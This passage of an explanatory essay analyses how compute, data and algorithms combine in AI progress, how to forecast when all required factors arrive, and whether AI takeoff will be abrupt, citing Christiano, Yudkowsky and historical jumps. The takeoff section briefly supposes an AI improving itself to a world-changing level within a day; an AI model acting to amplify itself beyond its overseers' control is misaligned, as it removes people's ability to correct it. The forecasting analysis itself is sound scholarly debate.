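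They began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They put older components back one at a time and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Most of the changes mattered little. The choice of schedule for slowing down training, for example, made less than 5% difference. Restoring the older formula for the response of the network's units raised the compute needed by 17%, and restoring the older way of telling the network where each word stands in the text raised it by 44%. The largest increase, 87%, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range back to its old position.

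Multiplying four such gains predicts that a Transformer with all four older components would need 3.55 times as much compute as a modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues call the combined gain "sub-multiplicative". The components are complements, even though that term suggests substitution. The separate gains were measured by *removing* parts from a finished system, and the modern parts suit each other, so removing any one of them does more damage than its share of the total. Gundlach and colleagues give the analogy of a modern car, which might run worse with a Model T engine than the Model T itself did. Complementarity inflates the separate gains in the same way that joint causes push shares of credit above 100%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because another reading of the same experiments gives 2.7 instead of 1.33.

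These small gains were about the same at every network size the team tested. In contrast, the gain from switching from the LSTM (long short-term memory network) to its successor, the Transformer, grew with training compute. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at a range of sizes, up to 29 million adjustable numbers for the Transformers. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, an estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. The rest of the loss fell in proportion to *C*^−0.067 for LSTMs and *C*^−0.093 for Transformers, where *C* is training compute.

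Because of the slight difference between those exponents, a Transformer can match an LSTM trained with compute *C* using compute proportional to only *C*^0.72. The saving grows as *C*^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in *C*. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating the same curves to about 10²² operations, a typical large training budget in 2023, gives a 352-fold saving.

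By this measure, compute and the Transformer are strong complements. But the curves give a different answer if one looks at the loss itself. The table shows the loss they predict, after subtracting 1.9:

| | 10¹⁶ operations | 10²² operations |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 |

Switching to a Transformer lowers the loss by about 0.56 at either budget, so the interaction contrast is almost exactly zero. But to make up that difference, an LSTM would need about 15 times the compute at the small budget and about 3,000 times at the large one. (These figures are higher than the savings above because here the LSTM has to reach the Transformer's lower loss.) The data don't show whether the gain should be measured in loss or in compute. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of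 improvement, as one more degree does for temperature. If so, whether compute and algorithms are complements "in general" has no answer. The question can still be answered for a particular target. In the table, getting the loss below 1 takes both the Transformer and the large budget.

The other gain that grew with scale came from a better way to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that the amount of data should grow just as fast as the model, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues used the DeepMind team's formula, rather than training new models, to calculate a gain of 3.7 times at 2023 levels of compute. This estimate assumes that developers followed the 2020 recommendation and then switched to the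 2022 one, which is unclear for many models.

The Chinchilla formula also shows how model size and data relate. If *N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, the loss is:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

A model with a billion parameters and ten billion training tokens has a loss of about 2.69. Making the model ten times larger lowers the loss by 0.19, using ten times the data lowers it by 0.31, and doing both lowers it by 0.50, exactly the sum. The interaction contrast is always zero because the formula adds a term for size to a term for data. But with ten billion tokens, the data term stays at 0.65, so the loss cannot fall below 2.34 however large the model is. A developer who needs a loss of 2.3 therefore cannot reach it without more data.

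Gundlach and colleagues account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the Transformer and the Chinchilla recipe. They suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small inventions may explain the rest of the 22,000-fold gain. The estimate is weakest in its extrapolation from the experiments to 2023 compute budgets, which are more than ten thousand times larger. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter can lower the total to 485 or raise it to 35,860. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning large ones as they have Transformers. The Transformer and the Chinchilla recipe account for most of the gain in all of these variations, so the finding that gains depend on scale is more reliable than the total.

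The measured rate of algorithmic progress can therefore depend on which algorithm is used as the baseline. If a developer trains a larger model every year with the same mixture-of-experts Transformer, which uses only part of the network for each token, its efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with compute. The gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who expects the 63% growth to continue with compute held fixed will be wrong, since the growing compute budget produced all of it.

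Gundlach and colleagues also warn that such an invention may look modest in small tests, and that some might even make small models worse. A lab without much compute could therefore have an important method without knowing it.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

Compute has a second role in AI, because researchers use it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, firms will use 2% more compute per worker. A common formula for research output from compute *K* and labour *L*, with equal weights, is:

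*F* = (½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose that a laboratory starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of research. It then gets 100 times as much labour and no more compute:

| σ | Research output |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 |
| 0 (the limiting case) | 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5 and compute is fixed, output never reaches twice its starting level, no matter how many researchers the laboratory hires, so any higher goal needs more compute. If σ is 2, about six times the labour is enough to triple output. If σ is zero, more of one input can't make up for a shortage of another.

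Economists call inputs complements if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The distinction is whether a shortage of one input eventually stops the other from being useful. The interaction contrast measures something slightly different, which is how much more doubling both inputs adds than the two separate doublings do. In this formula the contrast is always positive. It is 0.33 when σ is 0.5 and 0.09 when σ is 2, so inputs that economists call substitutes can still help each other.

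In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to find out whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more hardware. If σ is below 1, that is unlikely, because research output would hit a ceiling like the one in the table. They used 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year between 2014 and 2024.

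Two versions of the model give opposite results. In the first, the inputs are labour and research compute, and σ is estimated at 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the firm's largest models, so it replaces research compute with the number of such experiments the firm can run, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used for training. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

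Both answers rest on the fact that wages took up a falling share of the firms' spending. The first version uses the price of compute, which was falling sharply relative to wages, so the firms appear to have switched to the cheaper input. The second uses the price of an experiment nearly as large as the firms' largest models. Those models grew so quickly that this price rose relative to wages. In this version, the firms spent a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, as they would if they could not do without it.

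The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also insecure, because it falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of this check as similar to the others, but 0.89 is just below the threshold of 1, on the complements side.

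The disagreement is about how small an informative experiment can be. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) accepts that fixed hardware would slow automated research, but argues that better algorithms would reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers could run more of them. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this doesn't help because the same algorithms also make the largest models more powerful, and experiments have to keep pace with those models. The results of Gundlach and colleagues support the second version for inventions like the Transformer, whose value shows mainly at scale, and Forethought's view for the many small improvements that work equally well at any size.

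Economists have not resolved the matter since. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists labour, compute for experiments and compute for training as possible bottlenecks, depending on how strongly they complement each other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) between 0 and 1 for the tasks that make up research, but leaves shortages of compute for experiments and training to later work.

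### Dividing the credit

Despite these interactions, researchers often divide the credit for AI progress between compute and algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale and found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. GPT-5 was about that far ahead of GPT-4.5. To separate the causes, they described a model's capability as:

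*capability* = *k* × log(*training compute*) + *b*

Here *k* is the value of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from three families of Llama models, Meta's freely available language models, because the members of each family differ in size but share a training recipe. They attributed the progress that compute did not explain to *b*, which rose by about 0.3 units a year. On these figures, algorithms account for a little over half of the progress, and the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The uncertainty is large. Algorithms could contribute anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or between a fifth and nine-tenths of the total, and the yearly fall in compute could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold.

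The two shares add up to 100% because the formula adds two separate terms. It assumes that a better algorithm raises every model's score by the same amount, whatever the model's size. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms may also change *k*, which would make progress faster at 10²⁵ operations than at 10²¹, but they did not have enough data to check. Their estimates of *k* vary from 0.12 for Llama 3.1 to 0.20 for Llama 2, which may reflect noise or the interaction that the formula leaves out.

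An invented example shows what happens to the shares when *k* changes. Suppose that an old method gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁰ operations, and a new method gains 15:

| | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 20 | 40 |
| New method | 30 | 60 |

A developer that adopts both the new method and the larger compute budget gains 40 points. If the method comes first, it adds 10 points and compute adds 30. If compute comes first, each adds 20. The method's share of the credit is either a quarter or half, depending on the order. The 10-point difference between the method's two contributions is the interaction contrast, the gain that exists only because the developer has both. Analysts can split those 10 points equally, but that is only a convention.

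The separate figures are still useful for specific questions. With the budget held at 10²² operations, the new method would have added 10 points, which is the figure to use when considering a limit on compute. The larger budget without the new method would have added 20 points, which is the figure to use when considering what will happen if researchers run out of ideas. Neither figure is a share of the 40 points, and they add up to only 30.

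This also explains how Kaplan could write in December 2026 both that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities and that compute was still crucial to AI research. The first statement is about what improved the finished models, and the second is about what researchers need to find better algorithms. If finding them requires large experiments, part of the credit for algorithms belongs to the compute used to discover them. A limit on training compute alone would leave those experiments as a source of progress, while a limit on all of a laboratory's compute would reduce both training and experiments. The estimate of 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed comes from a period when the leading laboratories' computing power was growing quickly, so it may be too high if that growth slows.

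## Forecasting the date when every factor must be present

If a demanding target requires compute, data and a new method, no model can reach it until all three are available. A forecaster who knows roughly when each factor will arrive still has to work out when the last one will.

### The latest arrival

Suppose that a capability has only one route, that the route needs *n* factors, and that each factor stays available once it has arrived. If the factors arrive at times *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, the capability arrives at:

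*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ)

The capability is possible by time *t* only if every factor has arrived by then. If the factors are independent, the probability is therefore the product of the separate probabilities:

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = P(*T*₁ ≤ *t*) × P(*T*₂ ≤ *t*) × … × P(*T*ₙ ≤ *t*)

The same formula holds for a network that must learn several component abilities, with training steps in place of years. Using it to predict when AI capabilities will appear is an inference from Rothman's model, and the example below is invented.

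Four factors are all missing today. Each arrives at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, so the average wait for any one of them is ten years. The chance that a particular factor has arrived by year *t* is 1 − e^(−0.1*t*), and the chance that all four have is that number to the fourth power:

| Years from now | One particular factor | All four |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 63% | 16% |
| 20 | 86% | 56% |
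| 30 | 95% | 82% |

A particular factor has a 50% chance of arriving within seven years, but the chance that all four have arrived doesn't reach 50% until more than 18 years have passed. The first arrival takes 2.5 years on average, because it can be any of the four. The second takes another 3.3 years, the third another 5, and the last another 10, for an average total of 20.8 years. For almost half of that time, three factors are present but the capability is still absent.

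Real factors seldom arrive at equal rates, and one slow factor can largely determine when all of them are present. If three of the four took two years on average and the fourth took twenty, the chance of having all four by year 10 would be 38.6%. The chance of having the slow one would be 39.3%, so ignoring the other three would change the forecast by less than one percentage point.

The formula also assumes that work on all the factors happens at the same time. If work on each could start only when the previous one was finished, the waits would add up. Four factors would then take 40 years on average, and the chance of finishing by year 10 would fall from 16% to 1.9%.

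### Counting the factors in place

The outlook changes a great deal as factors arrive, even though the capability itself remains absent:

| Factors present | Chance of the capability within a year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008% | 2.4% |
| One | 0.09% | 6% |
| Two | 0.9% | 15% |
| Three | 9.5% | 39% |

Each time another factor arrives, success in the next year becomes about ten times as likely. The capability's record doesn't show these increases, because every attempt fails until the last factor is present.

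Relying on that record can even move a forecast in the wrong direction. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1/(*n* + 2) for the next year after *n* years without it, so the estimate falls from 8.3% after ten years to 4.5% after twenty. In the four-factor example, the chance in the next year rises from 0.008% at the start to 4.6% after ten years of failure and 7.7% after twenty, because the missing factors have had longer to arrive.

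Someone who knew the rates but could not see which factors had arrived would correctly put the chance at 4.6% after ten years. In 44% of such cases, three factors are present and the chance is 9.5%, while in the other 56% it is below 1%. Counting the factors in place can therefore give a better forecast than the capability's own history, but it does not estimate the size of the jump.

Counting the missing factors gives a reliable forecast only if the list of factors is complete. A forecaster who sees three of four known factors in place will estimate 9.5%, but if an unnoticed fifth factor is also missing, the true figure is 0.9%.

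### Common causes and other routes

The factors behind AI progress are unlikely to be independent, since the same investors pay for computers, data and researchers. In the extreme case, a single common cause produces all four factors at once, and the chance that all four are present by year 10 is 63%, the same as for a single factor.

An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose each factor arrives independently at a rate of 0.05 a year, and a surge of investment, also with a rate of 0.05 a year, would deliver any factors still missing. Each factor still has a 63% chance of arriving by year 10, but the chance of having all four by then is now 41%. The surge has a 39% chance of happening within ten years, and if it doesn't, there is a small chance that all four factors arrive separately.

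Dependence can also lower the joint probability. If work on one factor takes money and engineers away from another, having all four by year 10 may be less likely than 16%. When each factor has a 63% chance, the joint probability can be anywhere from zero to 63%. By year 20, when each has an 86% chance, the range is 46% to 86%. Unless every factor is nearly certain, we can infer very little about the joint probability from the separate chances without some idea of how the factors are connected.

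Other routes always raise the probability or leave it unchanged. Multiplying along a single route gives only the probability of *that route*, and the "unnecessary" in Mackie's INUS condition is a reminder that there may be others. In Mackie's notation, where AX is one route and Y stands for the alternatives, the probability of the capability is:

P(AX or Y) = P(AX) + P(Y) − P(AX and Y)

A second, independent route with four factors of the same kind raises the year-10 figure from 16% to 29%. If the second route needs only two factors, the figure rises to 50% instead. If the two routes share three factors and differ only in the fourth, the figure rises only to 22%, because each shared factor can still delay both routes.

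### A forecast with ten steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is a real forecast of this kind, written for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It defines "transformative AGI" as, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This excludes superhuman AI that is too expensive and cheap AI that is good at some tasks but poor at others.

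They listed ten steps and estimated the probability of each by 2043, assuming that the steps before it had succeeded:

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
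| A massive increase in chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

The result is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that only unreasonably high probabilities would raise it above 1%. Most of the reduction comes from the three hardware steps (cost, robots, and chips and power), which have a combined probability of 4.4%. The two software steps have a combined probability of 24%, and the probability of avoiding all five risks of derailment is 38%.

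With ten steps, moderate disagreement about each step's probability becomes very large disagreement about their product. The ten estimates have a geometric mean of 58%. A mean of 80% would give a product of 11%, and a mean of 90% would give 35%.

The forecast also depends on whether every step is necessary. Robots probably are, because "nearly all valuable tasks" includes a great deal of physical work. Learning faster than humans is less clearly necessary, because machines might learn at human speed and then copy what one had learned to all the others. If this alternative had an independent 50% chance of working, the probability of the learning step would rise from 40% to 70%, but the total probability would rise only from 0.4% to 0.7%.

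Omitting a route that bypasses the whole list changes the forecast far more. For instance, AI that is too expensive and uneven to be transformative yet might still be good enough at research to improve algorithms, chips and robots in ways the ten steps do not describe. If such a route had an independent 5% chance of success by 2043, the total would be 5.4%, almost all of it from the omitted route. A very low probability for one route is informative about the outcome only if the forecaster is nearly sure there are no others.

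### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for what he saw as a common error in forecasts of this form. His example was an August 2015 article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican presidential nominee. Six stages with a 50% chance each give a combined chance of 1.6%. Trump won the nomination. His win alone cannot refute the forecast, since events with a 2% probability sometimes happen, so the objection has to be to the method.

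Yudkowsky does not dispute the arithmetic. For any four events, it is a theorem that:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

Yudkowsky's main complaint, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people estimate the probabilities of later stages without really supposing that the earlier ones succeeded. If Trump had won the early contests, that would suggest he was a stronger candidate than he seemed in August 2015 and that such a candidate could win. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages without updating his original view of Trump.

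The investment surge example shows how much this can matter. Each factor has a 63% chance of arriving by year 10. If one has arrived, a surge is more likely to have happened, so the chance that a second has also arrived is 77%. Given two, the chance of a third is 88%, and given three, the chance of the fourth is 95%. Multiplying these probabilities gives the correct 41%, whereas using 63% for all four factors would give 16%.

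Another part of the complaint is that numbers like 95% can look reckless. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article that sets out Yudkowsky's argument, cites the prediction markets of late March 2016, which gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination. This implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did. People who have read about overconfidence may hesitate to give any stage 90%, and the underestimates then multiply. Twenty stages at 90% each give a combined probability of 12%, even if each is really almost certain. The article warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add stages.

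*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims, with 75% confidence, that multiplying conditional probabilities gives systematically low answers. Since the formula is exact, any such bias must come from the stages people choose and the probabilities they assign.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have a partial answer. They explicitly used conditional probabilities, so they did not make the simple mistake of multiplying ten unconditional ones. Their conditional probabilities also need not rise from step to step, as those in the surge example do, because the steps differ in difficulty. They also consider whether their framework would make anything look unlikely, and point out that it gives 41% for 2100. The ten steps would have to average 91% to produce that figure, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were evidently willing to use high probabilities when the deadline was distant.

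They also argue that a list of steps draws attention to the many futures in which AI advances a long way and still falls short of their definition. This is an advantage over a single overall guess, which two people may share for incompatible reasons. With a list, a critic can say which step is wrong. The list would remain useful even to someone who entirely rejected the final estimate of 0.4%.

Their weak point is that the steps share a deadline. If the algorithms arrive in 2041, there are two years left to build robots and factories, and if they arrive in 2028 there are fifteen. The date of the first step therefore affects the chances of several others, much as the surge of investment does. Assuming only that the algorithms arrive "by 2043" mixes these cases together. The right figure for a later step is an average over all the possible arrival dates, which people are not good at working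 out in their heads.

### The opposite error

Multiplication became popular among forecasters partly as a way to correct a different mistake, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts, though it never can be. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who described the fallacy, asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would be broken off. The second group gave the higher probability. Adding the invasion made the story less likely, but more convincing because it supplied a reason for the break.

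A story about AI can persuade in the same way. "A laboratory finds a new training method, uses it to automate research and reaches superhuman AI" cannot be more probable than "superhuman AI arrives", even though it sounds more plausible. Anyone persuaded by the story should ask how probable each part is, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did.

Detailed scenarios can still be useful if readers do not treat them as single predictions. *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described AI development almost month by month. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of its pace, which they later revised up to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If a scenario has fifty independent details, each 90% likely, an average of 45 will be right, but the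 chance that all fifty are right is only 0.5%. A good grade therefore supports the scenario's general picture and estimated speed, but its exact sequence of events remains as improbable as before.

An optimist can inflate a forecast by adding up overlapping routes as if they were independent, just as a sceptic can deflate one by listing stages. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. But if all ten need the same missing factor, and that factor has a 20% chance of arriving in time, the combined chance cannot exceed 20%.

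### What recent forecasts can test

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had predicted. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Some of the larger misses were:

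| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
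| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of a survey of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

People can evidently predict progress that is much too slow without committing the multiple-stage fallacy. Hardly any of these questions involved a list of steps, and nothing shows that the forecasters multiplied anything, so the results are not a test of multiplied forecasts. Todd gives other reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often placed his estimates halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also overlooked that, on a steady logarithmic trend, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

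The misses are also not independent. Mathematics, programming and revenue all benefited from the same faster progress, so the five misses in the table partly reflect a single surprise. The surge of investment therefore affects the grading of forecasts too. This suggests that forecasters who treated the software factors as separate would have underestimated the chance that they would arrive together.

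In his original article of March 2025, Todd argued that four drivers of progress would all keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, giving models more computation when they answer, and the surrounding software that lets them act as agents. So far all four have. If each had had an independent 80% chance, the chance of all four would have been 41%. But they are not independent, and rapid progress may not have required all of them, so their success is weak evidence about whether multiplying their probabilities would have worked.

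Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Such effects require a capable model, and firms must also adopt it and reorganise their work. The lag between capable models and economic effects fits the latest-arrival model, in which outcomes with more requirements come later, but slow adoption of a single technology could also explain it.

The record mainly covers the software steps among Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten. Their 60% estimate for the algorithms looks too low after the results in mathematics and programming. The evidence on fast learning is narrower, because a computer can check a proof or run a program in moments, while a machine learning to nurse patients would get slower and more expensive feedback. Revenue of $100 billion a year shows that customers find AI worth its price for a lot of work. But the cost step concerns AI that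 can replace a person at nearly any task, and at the end of 2025 AI was assisting with only 5.7% of work tasks. Todd's comparison does not directly test robots or the supply of chips and power.

Three and a half of the twenty years have passed without any of the five risks derailing AI progress. If the risks are spread evenly over time, the chance of avoiding them all until 2043 has risen from 38% to about 45%. With that change and both software steps treated as certain, the product would still be only 2%. Anyone who thinks the forecast is far too low must therefore dispute the estimates for the hardware steps, or argue that the early success of the software makes those steps more likely. The second argument has some force, because AI that can already do difficult research has 17 years to help with chips and robots, and its revenue can help pay for them.

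Estimating how much more likely the hardware steps have become requires a conditional forecast, and forecasters have little experience with those. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Skill at conditional forecasting is slow to measure because a forecast of what will happen if cheap robots arrive can be checked directly only if they do.

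## How large the jump is, and whether gradual progress is likelier

Knowing when the last factor will arrive does not settle how much difference it will make. The complete set might produce a feeble ability that takes years to become useful, or one far ahead of anything people have built before. The case for a large jump can be reconstructed from Rothman's model as five premises, although nobody in the dispute over abrupt AI progress seems to state it in this form:

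1. The capability needs several factors together.
2. An incomplete set achieves little.
3. The missing factor arrives fast relative to the trend.
4. The other factors have built up a surplus, so there is more of each than the capability needs.
5. No other method already performs nearly as well.

An invented example shows why these premises matter. Suppose performance equals the lowest of three levels, with the method at 10, data at 40 and compute at 70. If a breakthrough raises the method to 80, performance jumps from 10 to 40, where data become the limit. The size of the jump is therefore the smallest surplus, meaning the smallest amount by which another input exceeded the method's old level. If the method had instead improved by two units a year, performance would have risen gradually to 40 over 15 years. If another technique could already reach 38, the breakthrough would raise the record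 by only two units.

The size of the discontinuity, in years, is the gain over the previous record divided by that record's yearly growth, minus the years since the record was set.

### Planes, missiles and the Atlantic

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a jump that fits this argument well. Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, and passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. Powered flight began in 1903, but the first planes covered only hundreds of feet. A non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles, so planes became faster for years without affecting the transatlantic record. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a converted bomber in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that this was equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

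Nearly all of the jump built up before planes had the range to cross the ocean. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour (26 knots), which the record-holding liners averaged in about 1909. As Grace points out, a Wright Flyer that could cross the ocean would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By 1919 the bomber averaged 106 knots, so planes had gained about 5 knots a year. If that gain of 80 knots equaled 351 years of progress by ships, ships had been gaining little more than a fifth of a knot a year. On those rough figures, each year without the range added more than twenty years to the jump. If planes had acquired the range in 1911, they would have entered the record at about 66 knots, and the jump would have been about 180 years.

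This also shows that the missing factor can improve gradually and still cause a jump, if the capability requires a minimum amount of it. The range of planes grew over sixteen years, but a plane that could fly 1,500 miles was as useless for a non-stop crossing as one that could fly 15. If the crossing had required no minimum range, planes would have overtaken ships early in the century, and the record would have begun to rise faster without jumping.

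The next great jump in crossing speed came in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts its speed at about 10,000 knots, compared with a previous record of 288 knots, and the discontinuity at about 500 years. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to start fast to go far. If we ignore air resistance and the Earth's curvature, a missile launched at 45 degrees with a horizontal speed of *h* metres a second travels 2*h*²/9.8 metres. To cover 1,600 miles, *h* must be about 3,600 metres a second, or 7,000 knots.

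This kind of missile could not have produced a smaller jump. AI Impacts calculates that the discontinuity would have been less than a century of progress only if the missile had flown at less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres. Grace concludes that people could plausibly have forecast the jump by noticing that rockets were gaining speed faster than planes. The jump was not inevitable, since planes might have reached such speeds first, but anyone following both trends could have seen that planes would not do so soon.

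A forecaster could calculate a minimum size for the missile's jump because a physical law links a missile's speed to its range. No such law linked a plane's speed to its range, so a forecaster in 1910 would have had to extrapolate both. AI capabilities seem more like the plane's. For example, nobody has a formula for how good a model will be at programming by the time it can plan well enough to work alone, but a forecaster can measure the two abilities separately.

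### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputes the premise that an incomplete set achieves little. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the world. His test for gradual progress is whether world output doubles over some four-year period, which takes growth of about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. He has since put the chance of the abrupt alternative, a one-year doubling without an earlier four-year one, at about 30%.

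Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that such precursors nearly always exist but often make little difference. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a pile of material that could almost sustain one. In a chain reaction, the number of neutrons in each generation is the previous number times a multiplication factor. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons become about 45 if the factor is 0.999 and about 22 billion if it is 1.001, even though the two factors differ by only about 0.2%.

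He also argued that no earlier company with 95% of Amazon's ideas has a tenth of its value, and that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions a year before it. These examples are weaker, because customers favor market leaders for reasons besides the quality of their technology.

Some historical evidence supports each of them. In 1986 researchers discovered a ceramic that lost all electrical resistance below about 30 kelvin, which was not far above the existing trend. The following year a related ceramic did so at over 90 kelvin, one of the largest jumps that Grace found. As Christiano would expect, a slightly worse version had come first, but only a year earlier. Planes that could fly 1,000 miles came before planes that could cross the Atlantic. They were only slightly worse as planes, but they were useless for the crossing. Whether a precursor gives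 useful warning depends on what it is slightly worse at and how long it takes for something better to replace it.

Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's "before" could mean five days as easily as five years. Christiano answered that if some AI could improve itself to a world-changing level in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have got there first. They therefore disagree about what happens just below the threshold. Christiano thinks a weaker system would go through the same process more slowly, while Yudkowsky thinks the process may die out, as a nuclear chain reaction does when the neutron multiplication factor is 0.999.

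Events since 2021 have not settled the question. The $100 billion yearly revenue rate that OpenAI and Anthropic reached in July 2026 fits Christiano's expectation of valuable precursors, but Yudkowsky had said he could imagine a $100 billion business in AI companions by 2031. AI has had no large effect on GDP so far, even though it can solve famous open problems in mathematics. This fits Yudkowsky's view that regulation and slow adoption would keep capable AI from showing up in economic output, but it does not show that capability jumped.

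Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, suggests that a new technology almost always has very little practical value at first, but that it then improves very quickly. If AI follows this pattern, the first model with a dangerous ability will probably not be very dangerous, but a better one may soon follow.

People can also supply what a machine lacks. AI Impacts considers the argument that a machine needs a minimum level of many skills to replace a person, and that by the time it reaches that level in all of them, it will be far better than people at some. For example, cars that can drive themselves safely everywhere might be superhuman at noticing bicycles, so cyclists' safety could jump when such cars became common. AI Impacts replies that new technology usually helps people before it replaces them. Drivers already steer while computers choose the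 route. In Rothman's terms, the driver is the missing slice, so each machine skill becomes useful as soon as it is good enough to help.

AI Impacts concedes that this does not work for every skill, because a human driver cannot use the speed of a fast computer that steers badly. Similarly, if a model writes code a hundred times as fast as a programmer, but a programmer has to check each step, only part of the benefit of that speed is available. The rest would arrive all at once if models became reliable enough to work unchecked.

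### The missing gear and the secret sauce

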